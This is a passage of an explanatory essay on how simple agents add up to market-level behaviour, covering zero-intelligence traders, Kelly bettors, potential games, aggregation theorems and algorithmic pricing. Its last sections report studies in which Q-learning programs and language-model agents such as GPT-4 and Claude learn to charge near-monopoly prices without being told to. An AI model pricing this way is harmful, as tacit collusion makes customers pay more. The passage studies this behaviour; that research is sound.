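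The rules of trading also matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication in which the original result depended crucially on an unnoticed assumption about resampling, in which traders draw fresh offers after each trade. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks. Ladley also describes later simulations in which Gode and Sunder changed the rules one at a time. Efficiency rose when the auction collected everyone's offers before matching the best ones, although the market then took longer to find a price.

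The experiments support the claim that traders who only avoid losses can produce nearly the greatest possible gains from trade, if the auction gives them enough chances to find each other. This is narrower than the famous claim. The market behaves as if it aimed at those gains, and the result is fairly robust, since it held under five patterns of supply and demand. A steady price, however, seems to require traders who learn.

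### A market that learns while its members do not

Learning can also take place in the distribution of money. Suppose Ann and Ben each have £50 and bet on repeated tosses of the same coin. Ann is certain that the probability of heads is 0.8, Ben is certain that it is 0.5, and neither ever changes their mind. Before each toss, they each divide all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. After the toss, they split the whole pool in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

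| | On heads | On tails | Money after heads | Money after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | £40 | £10 | £61.54 | £28.57 |
| **Ben** | £25 | £25 | £38.46 | £71.43 |
| **Total** | £65 | £35 | £100 | £100 |

Since £65 of the £100 is on heads, a ticket that pays £1 on heads costs 65p. The price is 0.65, the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth. If the coin lands heads, Ann has 8/13 of the money and Ben 5/13. They bet on the next toss exactly as before, but the price is now

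$$\frac{8}{13}\times 0.8 + \frac{5}{13}\times 0.5 \approx 0.685.$$

Compare an observer who doesn't bet, and who thinks at the start that Ann and Ben are equally likely to be right. Her probability of heads is 0.65. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says that after one head she should believe Ann with probability

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.5}=\frac{8}{13},$$

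so her new probability of heads is also about 0.685. The price has moved exactly as her opinion should, although neither bettor has an opinion that moves. After ten tosses with eight heads, in any order, Ann would have about 87% of the money and the price would be about 0.76.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves this for any number of bettors. The bettors follow the Kelly rule, which sets each stake to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Under this rule, Ann and Ben end up with the same money as in the table. In one of the paper's simulations, 100 bettors with random fixed beliefs bet on a fair coin 150 times, and the price stayed extremely close to the proportion of heads so far.

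They also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the outcomes arise. A forecast's log loss on each toss is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Over all the tosses, the market's total loss can exceed that of any bettor by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that bettor's initial share of the wealth. With two equally rich bettors, this limit is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, even after a million tosses. But the guarantee is only relative to the people betting. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time, Ben gradually takes Ann's money and the price settles near 0.5, because nobody in this market gives heads a lower probability.

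The market also adapts more slowly the longer one bettor has been winning. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.8 until someone secretly replaces it with a fair one. If the switch comes after ten typical tosses, Ann and Ben are level again after about nine more, but if it comes after a thousand, they need about 860. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that more cautious betting makes the price depend more on recent tosses. When each of 100 bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price behaved like an average in which each toss counted 4% less than the one after it. Such a price keeps fluctuating even if the coin stays the same, but it should adjust sooner after a switch.

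In real economies people also decide how much to spend. The economists Alvaro Sandroni, in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in 2006, worked out when markets still favour accurate beliefs. On Blume and Easley's account, people with less accurate beliefs end up with a vanishing share of wealth if everyone is equally patient, people can trade claims on every possible event, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Under these conditions, how much people dislike risk doesn't affect who keeps a lasting share.

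Patience matters because accuracy only helps those who reinvest their winnings. If the coin favours heads at 0.8, Ann's wealth grows about 21% faster than Ben's per toss. If she spends more than about 18% of her money after every toss while Ben spends nothing, he will end up with almost all of it, and the price will drift towards his mistaken estimate of 0.5. The result can also fail where people can't trade some risks, because a person who overestimates the return on savings may save more than his better-informed neighbours and outlast them. The people in these models also choose their stakes sensibly, given what they believe. If Ann put everything on heads every time, the first tail would ruin her, however good her estimate was.

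### What two competing firms maximise

Competition between a few large firms can also have an as-if objective, though an odd one. Suppose two firms sell the same product, at a cost of 1 per unit. They choose their outputs, $q_1$ and $q_2$, at the same time, and the price is 13 minus total output. The first firm's profit is then $(12-q_1-q_2)\,q_1$, and the second's is the same with the labels exchanged. Now consider

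$$P = 12(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-q_1q_2.$$

Whenever one firm alone changes its output, $P$ changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. For example, if both firms start at 3 and the first increases its output to 4.5, its profit rises from 18 to 20.25 and $P$ rises from 45 to 47.25. The second firm's best response is 3.75, which raises its profit and $P$ by about 0.56 each. As the firms continue to adjust in turn, each to maximize its own profit, $P$ rises towards its maximum at the Nash equilibrium, where both firms produce 4.

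Nobody in the industry wants $P$ to be large or has any reason to calculate it. $P$ is neither the firms' joint profit nor welfare (buyers' gains plus profits).

| Output of each firm | Price | Joint profit | Welfare | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | **36** | 54 | 45 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 64 | **48** |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | **72** | 36 |

A single owner of both firms would produce 6 in total, and a planner who cared about welfare would produce 12. The competing firms produce 8. An observer who assumed that an industry serves either its owners or the public would therefore predict the wrong output.

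In 1996, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named games with a function like $P$ "potential games" and called the function a potential. If such a game has finitely many possible choices, players who take turns making any change that benefits them must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, because each change raises the potential, which can't rise forever.

Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asks when a few competing firms behave as if they were one agent maximising a "fictitious" objective. She starts from two extremes, a monopolist that maximises profit and a competitive industry that behaves as if it maximised welfare. In the example, the potential for any number of firms is welfare minus half the sum of the squares of their outputs. With one firm, this equals its profit. With a hundred equal firms, it is nearly the same as welfare, because the amount subtracted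 at equilibrium is less than 1, out of a welfare of about 72.

Slade also shows that equilibria which are not maxima of the fictitious objective are generally unstable. For example, when two people meet in a narrow corridor and each is equally likely to step to either side, neither can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if one becomes slightly more likely to step to one side, the other does best to go the opposite way, and they soon settle on a way of passing that always works.

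Some games have no potential. Suppose a well-known brand wants its packaging to look different from a cheap imitator's, while the imitator wants its own to look the same. If both use red, the brand switches to blue, the imitator follows, the brand goes back to red, and the imitator follows again. Each change benefits whoever makes it, yet after four changes they are back where they started, so no single quantity can have risen at every step.

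Even where a potential exists, the firms don't necessarily keep any particular result constant. If a fire limits the first firm to 2 units, total output drops from 8 to 6. The second firm then raises its output from 4 to 5, which makes up half of the loss, a weaker adjustment than the town's bakeries made. The potential also describes firms that respond only to the current round, so two firms that hold each other at 3 units by threatening to retaliate are no longer increasing it.

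### Sensible households, inconsistent totals

In the examples so far, simple or selfish behaviour has added up to something orderly, but orderly behaviour can also add up to something disorderly. Two households each spend £12 a week on rice and beans. The first buys six bags of rice and spends the rest on beans, while the second buys six bags of beans and spends the rest on rice. Rice costs £2 a bag and beans £1 in the first week, and the prices are reversed in the second.

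| | Week 1: rice £2, beans £1 | Week 2: rice £1, beans £2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First household** | 6 rice, 0 beans | 6 rice, 3 beans |
| **Second household** | 3 rice, 6 beans | 0 rice, 6 beans |
| **Total** | 9 rice, 6 beans | 6 rice, 9 beans |

Each household has a clear order of priorities and sticks to it. But if a single shopper with £24 a week had bought their combined totals, no consistent set of preferences could explain her choices. In week 1 she could have bought week 2's basket for £21, and in week 2 she could have bought week 1's basket for £21, but both times she turned it down. The inconsistency arises because, when beans are cheap, the household that puts beans first has money left over for rice, so the two households together buy more of whichever food is more expensive.

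Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s how general this problem is. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their results for an economy in which people only exchange goods they already have. Excess demand is the amount that people want at given prices minus the amount they own. If every person has the well-behaved preferences of the textbooks, then

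1. total excess demand changes smoothly with prices, without jumps;
2. its total value is zero, because everyone stays within their budget;
3. it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that individual rationality implies nothing else about total excess demand. For any function with these three properties, there is a group of rational people whose total excess demand matches it at all prices above a minimum that can be set as close to zero as one likes.

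This matters for whether a market can restore a result after a disturbance. Economists would like to show that an economy has only one set of prices at which supply equals demand, and that prices return to it after a disturbance. The theorem implies that individual rationality guarantees neither. After a bad harvest, prices in an economy of rational people might settle at quite different levels, or might not settle. Kirman adds that the usual theory doesn't explain who changes prices, since it assumes that everybody takes them as given.

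Macroeconomists often avoided the difficulty by assuming that a whole population chooses like one rational person, the representative agent. Kirman thought this figure deserved "a decent burial", partly because a representative who matches people's total choices today may stop matching them when a policy changes. He cites a model of a rule on how much of their own money investors must put up when they borrow to buy shares. The rule constrains only some investors, so once it is in force, a different representative matches the total. Predictions based on the old one would therefore be wrong after a policy change, which is when a government needs them.

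In an example from the economist Michael Jerison, two consumers receive fixed shares of total income, and an imaginary representative consumer chooses exactly what the two choose in total. The representative prefers situation A to situation B, yet both consumers prefer B to A. An aggregate can thus behave as if it preferred an outcome that all its members consider worse.

Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that total demand can be just as irregular even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only under strong restrictions. One of these is that a person's tenth unit of a good adds as much satisfaction as the first.

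Economists can sometimes fit a single imaginary household to the data for a whole economy, but it explains very little if its tastes may shift whenever the fit would otherwise fail. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) simulated an economy of varied people who could not freely borrow or insure themselves, and who could not divide their labour into small amounts. A single household could account for the economy's totals only if it had peculiar or shifting tastes. Economists often find such tastes when they fit a single household to American data, too.

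Kirman goes too far when he writes that there is "simply no direct relation between individual and collective behavior". The three properties do carry over, and he himself reports cases in which differences between people make the total more orderly. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that consumers who choose at random within their budgets still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises. If thousands of households replaced the two careful ones and each split its £12 at random, with every split equally likely, they would spend an average of £6 on rice and £6 on beans. That buys 3 rice and 6 beans in week 1, and 6 rice and 3 beans in week 2. A single rational shopper could have made both of those choices, which was not true of the careful households' totals.

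Jean-Michel Grandmont found something similar in a more general model in 1991. If tastes are spread widely enough, people need only stay within their budgets for the economy to have a single, stable set of prices. In the limit, his example even produces a representative agent, an imaginary consumer with simple and consistent tastes whose choices match the economy's totals. As Kirman points out, this consumer does not meaningfully represent the actual people in the economy, and they need not be maximising anything.

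## How simple pricing algorithms come to charge high prices together

Some pricing software learns by trying prices and tracking what they earn, unlike Gode and Sunder's random traders, who learned nothing, and Ann and Ben, who never changed their minds about the coin. In simulations, two such programs often end up charging nearly as much as a single owner of both shops would, although neither is instructed to cooperate and they can't communicate. Economists have repeated this result many times since 2020 but still disagree about why it happens. The answer affects whether anything in such a market can be said to aim at high prices.

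### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 as a way for one decision-maker to learn about an unknown environment. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the total profit if the program takes that action in that situation and chooses well from then on. The discount factor $\delta$ determines how much less later profits count.

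In the two sellers' game, where each charges a high or a low price, the situation can be the pair of prices from the last round, so the table has four rows and two columns. In most rounds the program charges whichever price has the higher value in the current row. With probability $\varepsilon$ it chooses a price at random instead, because it has no information about demand or its rival and can only learn what a price earns by charging it.

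After each round the program corrects a single cell, the one for the situation it was in ($s$) and the price it charged ($p$):

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\text{profit} + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new situation, and the last term is the largest value in the row for $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far one result moves the old estimate.

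Suppose the rival charges the high price after any round in which both sellers charged the same price, and the low price otherwise. The profits are those from the earlier example: 10 each if both charge the high price, 6 each if both charge the low price, and 12 for the undercutter and 3 for the other seller if only one charges the low price. With a discount factor of 0.9, the accurate values are as follows.

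| Last round (own price, rival's price) | Charge high | Charge low |
|---|---|---|
| **High, high** | 100 | 98.4 |
| **High, low** | 89.4 | 96 |
| **Low, high** | 89.4 | 96 |
| **Low, low** | 100 | 98.4 |

A program with this table charges the high price in the top and bottom rows and the low price in the other two. Its rival follows the same rule, so the two would keep each other's prices high. If one undercut the other, both would charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price.

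The program has to find these numbers by trial and error. Suppose it starts with a mistaken value of 104 for undercutting after a round of high prices, and its learning rate is 0.15. It undercuts, earns 12, and moves to the third row, where the best value is 96. This gives a new estimate of $12 + 0.9 \times 96 = 98.4$, so the cell changes to $0.85 \times 104 + 0.15 \times 98.4 = 103.16$. If the other cells stay accurate, the value drops below 100 after eight such attempts, and from then on the program undercuts only when it experiments.

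If the rival always charges the low price, the accurate values in every row are 57 for the high price and 60 for the low price. A program with those values also always charges the low price. Two Q-learners could therefore settle at either price, depending on what happened as they learned. Neither table includes the rival's profit, an agreement or a punishment. Each program represents its own profit and uses it to choose a price, so it arguably has a simple intention, but not an intention to keep the market's prices high.

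A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will learn the best choices under fairly mild conditions. That guarantee no longer applies with two Q-learners, because each keeps changing the other's environment. This is why most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### Two programs in one market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in a market for similar but not identical products. The seller with the higher price loses some customers to its rival but not all of them, and some people buy nothing if both products are expensive. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers competed independently in a single round, both would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93. The programs choose from 15 prices that run from just below the competitive price to just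 above the monopoly price. Each program bases its price on both sellers' last prices, so its table has 225 rows, one for each pair of last prices, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge next, for a total of 3,375 cells.

The programs start by choosing prices entirely at random, then experiment less and less. In the case Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, a program still experiments two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, but only about 2% of the time after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session counted as finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any row of its table for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Nearly every session reached that point, after an average of about 400,000 rounds when the programs experimented little and several million when they experimented a lot.

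To measure how far profits rose, they calculated the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the sellers' average profit at the end, $\pi^N$ the profit from one round of independent competition, and $\pi^M$ the profit under a monopoly. It is 0 if the programs compete fully and 1 if they do as well as a monopolist. In this market each seller earns about 0.223 a round at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, so an average profit of 0.320 is a gain of 85%. Across all the learning and experimentation rates they tried, the gain was between 70% and 90%. Some other changes to the market reduced it more.

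| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, 15 prices | 85% |
| One seller's costs are half the other's | 76% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

The last figure is close to the competitive level, because rounding to the nearest price on the list could by itself produce a gain of about 12%.

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found something similar for sellers who take turns changing prices. He thought this more realistic, since competing programs are unlikely to update at the same moment. His sellers offer identical products, the cheaper one gets every customer, and each program responds only to its rival's current price. With a short list of possible prices, the programs often settled on a high price, and neither could gain by changing its own. With a longer list,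 they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one raised its price sharply. Klein notes that petrol prices often move this way. The average price over a cycle was still above his competitive benchmark, which allowed for some cycling.

### What a forced price cut reveals

High final prices don't show what keeps them high. To find out, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of programs had settled, then for one round made one of them charge whatever price would earn it the most in that round. The rival kept using its own table, and the other program went back to using its own in the next round.

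On average, the rival cut its price in the next round, and both programs then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, almost regardless of how deep the forced cut had been. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut lost more in the following rounds than it had gained. Klein ran the same kind of test and also found that his programs rewarded high prices and punished undercutting.

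This behaviour resembles the milder punishment in the two sellers' game, and a pair that recovers in this way has system-level agency.

Calvano and colleagues offered two further reasons to think that the programs had learned to punish. First, programs without a memory can't punish, and the threat of punishment can't deter programs designed to maximize only the current round's profit. Both kinds ended up charging close to competitive prices. Second, when the forced price cut was small, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argued that punishment would produce these further cuts, but a simple drift back to the earlier prices would not.

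### Other reasons for high prices

Prices can also stay high because the programs have never learned that undercutting is profitable. Economists call this spurious collusion, to distinguish it from genuine collusion, which punishment sustains. Calvano and colleagues were aware of this possibility. In a 2008 simulation, Waltman and Kaymak had found that programs that chose quantities rather than prices kept profits high even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits.

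This can happen when the programs tend to try the same prices at the same time. Suppose each seller in the two-price game averages what each price has earned, and the two charge the same price in a fraction $m$ of rounds, whichever price that is. The high price then earns $10m + 3(1-m)$ on average, and the low price earns $6m + 12(1-m)$. If the sellers experiment independently and $m$ is one half, the low price looks better because it averages 9 and the high price averages 6.5. But if their prices match in more than 9 rounds out of 13, the high price looks better, even though in every round a seller would earn more from the low price, whatever the other charged.

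Klein reports that Hansen, Misra and Pai found this effect with a program that tries whichever price could still plausibly be the best. When sales weren't too noisy, two such programs tried the same prices at the same time, and so never learned to undercut each other. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a market for identical goods, where two copies of a program of this type kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. But the effect may be fragile, since Klein mentions that small changes to the profits made it disappear in an older, similar model.

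Banchio and Mantegazza described how programs can synchronize their prices without being designed to, a process they called spontaneous coupling. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. When both sellers charge the low price, their estimates for that price fall together, while their estimates for the high price stay where they were when it last did well. Both are then likely to return to the high price at about the same time. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), they proved that the collusion disappears if the programs also update their estimates for the prices they didn't charge, by working out what those would have earned. In the two-price game, a program that does this every round will always rank the low price higher, because the low price earns more whatever the rival does. But the programs they studied had no memory, so they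 could not have learned to retaliate.

Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to too little experimentation. A program may undercut its rival a few times early on, while the rival is still choosing prices at random, get poor results, and stop undercutting before the rival's prices settle. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that this kind of lock-in is possible for any number of Q-learning firms and any finite list of prices, and gives a minimum probability that it happens. Once the experiments stop, the firms can keep charging high prices indefinitely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that other researchers found no collusion among Q-learners that experimented enough.

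Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that experiment at random, as theirs did, learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their main evidence is still how the programs respond to a forced price cut, so the dispute is largely about how to interpret that response.

### Testing the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market as Calvano and colleagues and then switched the learning off. They repeated the original test and got the same result. A forced price cut led to lower prices followed by a recovery in 98% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

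Then they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its own price in response, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51, and both then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already noticed this. A seller who wanted to keep prices high would have little reason to punish a rival for raising them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the pattern to the structure of the tables. In nine pairs out of ten, all 225 combinations of prices eventually lead back to the same long-run prices, so the pair recovers from any disturbance. Even pairs using tables of random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though more slowly.

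The overshooting may have a similar explanation. Calvano and colleagues mention that their programs set fairly competitive prices on average when away from the long-run prices. Even a small disturbance could then send both prices down before they came back.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price, up or down, is still a possible punishment rule. They therefore also calculated the most profitable plan each program could follow against its partner's fixed table, over any number of rounds. On average, this plan would have raised profits by 17.5%. Neither program could gain in only one of the 1,024 pairs. This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues, who reported that neither program could gain by changing its strategy in about half the sessions of their main experiment, and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. The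 results probably differ because the earlier calculation covered only a single departure from the usual prices, after which the program returned to its previous strategy. In five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, there was still 10.4% to gain.

These pairs of programs deter a simple price cut but not a well-planned one. The high prices last because neither program is still experimenting by the time the pair has settled. These prices are therefore hard to describe as an enforced agreement, and they are vulnerable to a competitor with better software.

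The programs did no better when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a seller that really punished undercutting, by charging a high price until somebody undercut it and low prices from then on. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs undercut it, and they faced low prices for good. The researchers wrote two sensible punishment rules into tables of the same size and both worked, so the programs' tables could have held such a rule, but training didn't produce one. As a program experiments less, it visits only a few rows of its table, so most cells keep their starting values or reflect a handful of trials. If this is why, a longer list of prices should weaken coordination, and it did. As the list grew from 15 prices to 200, the average price fell from 64% of the way between the competitive and the monopoly price to 23%.

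Pairing programs from different training runs also removed most of the effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had tried the same thing while the programs kept learning. The profit gain first fell from 85% to about 20%, but then rose again, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs took.

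The tendency to restore high prices therefore belongs to the pair. It would not carry over with either program to another market, whereas a manager who believed in high prices would bring that belief along. This makes the pair a clearer case of system-level agency than the bakeries or the rent cap, where people's own goals largely explain the overall result. But the agency is rather limited. With learning turned off, the pair returns to the same set of prices whatever has happened, even if costs have doubled.

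### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) argues that high prices can arise without punishment and without anyone failing to find the most profitable choice. Both sides of this dispute accept that one or the other is needed. In the paper's model, each round has one buyer, who will pay up to £1, and two sellers with no costs. The cheaper seller gets the sale. If prices are in whole pence, independent competition in a single round would bring them down to 2p or less.

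Suppose Rosa uses a no-regret algorithm. This means that over many rounds it earns, on average, at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices that her rival actually charged, apart from a shortfall that shrinks towards zero. Tom's program is much cruder. In every round it picks 100p with probability ¼, 50p with probability ¼ and 25p with probability ½, and it ignores everything that Rosa does. These are her best options:

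| Rosa's price | Chance that she is cheaper | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 99p | ¼ | 24.75p |
| 49p | ½ | 24.5p |
| 24p | 1 | 24p |

Rosa's algorithm learns to charge 99p almost all the time. Tom then makes the sale whenever he picks 50p or 25p, which earns him an average of 25p a round. Buyers pay nearly 50p on average, about 25 times the competitive price. Tom can't be threatening Rosa, since he never reacts to her, and Rosa's algorithm responds only to its own profits.

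Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that something similar happens with any no-regret algorithm, as long as the other seller earns at least as much as random pricing would. Both sellers then receive a fixed share of the monopoly revenue, however finely the price list is divided. The shares in the proofs are small, but the paper gives numerical evidence that average prices can reach at least $2/e$, or about 74%, of the monopoly price. The paper also considers a game in which the sellers choose algorithms instead of prices. If Rosa's algorithm meets a somewhat stricter standard, it forms a Nash equilibrium of this game with some fixed mixture of prices for Tom, so neither seller could earn more by switching algorithms alone.

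Rosa's algorithm does deter Tom from undercutting her in every round. If he always charged 98p, he would make every sale at first, but her algorithm would soon lower its price because 99p no longer earned anything, and Tom would end up worse off. This could be called a threat, but the algorithm doesn't respond to the undercutting as such. It would cut its price in just the same way if buyers had suddenly become poorer. Tom is deterred because Rosa has committed herself to an algorithm and leaves it running, as most sellers who buy pricing software do.

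The same high prices can arise whether or not Tom intends them. He may have worked out how Rosa's algorithm would respond and chosen his mixture to exploit it, in which case he intends the high prices. Or he may have tried a few mixtures and kept the most profitable one, without even knowing that Rosa exists. In either case, neither program contains threats, and only Tom could have the goal of keeping prices high.

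*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out that high prices can persist only if at least one seller's algorithm fails the stricter standard. An algorithm meets that standard if the seller would not have gained by replacing any one of its prices with another wherever that price occurred. Tom falls far short, because against a rival who charges 99p, he would have earned 98p a round by always charging 98p. This calculation assumes that Rosa would have kept her price at 99p, which she probably would not have done for long.

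### Slow learning and identical programs

The most common objection to the Q-learning results is that the programs take too long to learn. With moderate settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds, which would take about eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, makes the related criticism that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, a profit 100 rounds from now is worth only 0.6% as much as the same profit today, so what a program learned after half a million rounds would hardly matter to a firm with that objective.

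Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to rise long before a session settles, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation, where a whole session takes a few seconds. But the program would then face a rival it hadn't trained with, and most of the coordination would disappear until the two had learned again.

Slow learning can also delay competition. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning programs (not including Q-learning) in every possible pairing, with identical goods. Most pairs ended up with competitive prices, but pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took around 600,000 rounds to reach them. Pairs that used their rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned took fewer than 10,000. Customers can therefore pay high prices for a long time simply because the sellers' programs haven't yet learned to compete.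 Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that some newer programs, built on large language models, reach high prices far more quickly, within a few dozen rounds.

Another objection is that nearly all the simulations pair a program with a copy of itself, a choice *Artificial Collusion* criticizes. Identical programs are more likely to synchronize their experiments, and a seller has no obvious reason to buy the same software as its competitor. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, 25 of the 28 pairings were competitive after ten million rounds. Of the other three, two paired different programs and one paired a program with its own copy, which produced by far the highest prices. Rosa and Tom's algorithms also have nothing in common. Lee found that mixing different language models in one market did not by itself reduce collusion.

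The objection that real sellers may not use Q-learning is harder to answer. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* says there is no evidence that the method is widespread in pricing. Klein thinks firms are unlikely to rely on it alone and treats it as a proof of concept.

### Petrol stations and flats

Evidence from real markets is scarce, partly because firms rarely reveal what software they use. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations from 2016 to 2019 without a list of those that had bought pricing software. In the 2020 version of their study, as Klein describes it, they looked for stations whose pricing changed in a way that suggested they had started using such software. They also corrected for stations choosing whether to adopt it, since a station might do so just when its profits were about to rise anyway.

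Margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose by an average of 28% if both adopted the algorithms. Lee, citing the version published in 2024, reports that margins didn't rise if only one did.

This contrast suggests that the software affected competition itself. If it had only helped stations predict demand or cut waste, a station without competitors should have gained from it, and so should a station that was the only adopter in a pair. The margins also rose gradually, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

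A station that changed its prices more often because of a new manager could be wrongly counted as an adopter. The study also can't show what happened inside the programs. Those margins could have come from two programs that punished each other, two that had stopped experimenting too early, or a pair like Rosa and Tom. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run the actual software and interfere with its prices, as they have done with Q-learners.

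Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied rents in American apartment buildings, where some managers used pricing software. Managers who used it raised rents more than other managers when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak, as better information about demand would lead them to do. But Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination. A model in which users of the software took account of each other's profits fitted the rents better than a model in which each landlord set prices independently.

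Pricing software shared by landlords, as in the RealPage litigation, may work through a different mechanism from the one in the petrol market. The landlords hand their pricing to a single company, which can see how its recommendations to one building affect another. Two programs that learn separately have no such company linking them. If the company wrote its software to take those effects into account, somebody intended the result, even if no landlord did.

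## Language-model agents as sellers and negotiators

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A shop can use one to set its prices, and a person can use one to haggle for a second-hand bike. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model has been trained on a huge amount of text, some of it about price wars, before it sets its first price. It also writes down its plans, so researchers can look for a plan to keep prices high, or swap one plan for another to see whether the price changes.

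### A change of wording

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave the first demonstration in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They put two agents built on GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed for Q-learners. Each round, an agent received its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent had no other record of earlier rounds. The agent then wrote new notes and set a price. Fish and colleagues told each agent to treat the user's long-run profit as the "TOP PRIORITY". They didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or reveal that the rival was a program.

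Fish and colleagues compared two versions of these instructions, which differed only in a few lines. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs of 300 rounds each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher ones, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. When asked, agents given the first version consistently agreed that a lower price usually sells more, so the wording seems to have changed what they gave weight to rather than what they knew. A shopkeeper who wrote the first version probably wouldn't intend to collude with competitors.

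One reason for the high prices, judging by the agents' notes, may be a fear of price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound all 42 runs to points in the first 13 rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. The agent then charged substantially more than it had with its own notes. They call the fear of price wars a contributing factor, which seems about right, since fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned one. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases, though this effect faded over several rounds. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the main results held when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

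### Four models in one market

To see what happens when competing sellers use different software, Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model) with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each market had four sellers, who received a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' first set of instructions and couldn't communicate. Lee tested each model on its own, every pair of models with two sellers each, and all four models together. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. With a cost of 1, independent competition would produce a price of about 1.33, and a single owner of all four firms would charge about 2.05. The profit gain is again 0 under full competition and 100% under a monopoly.

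| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
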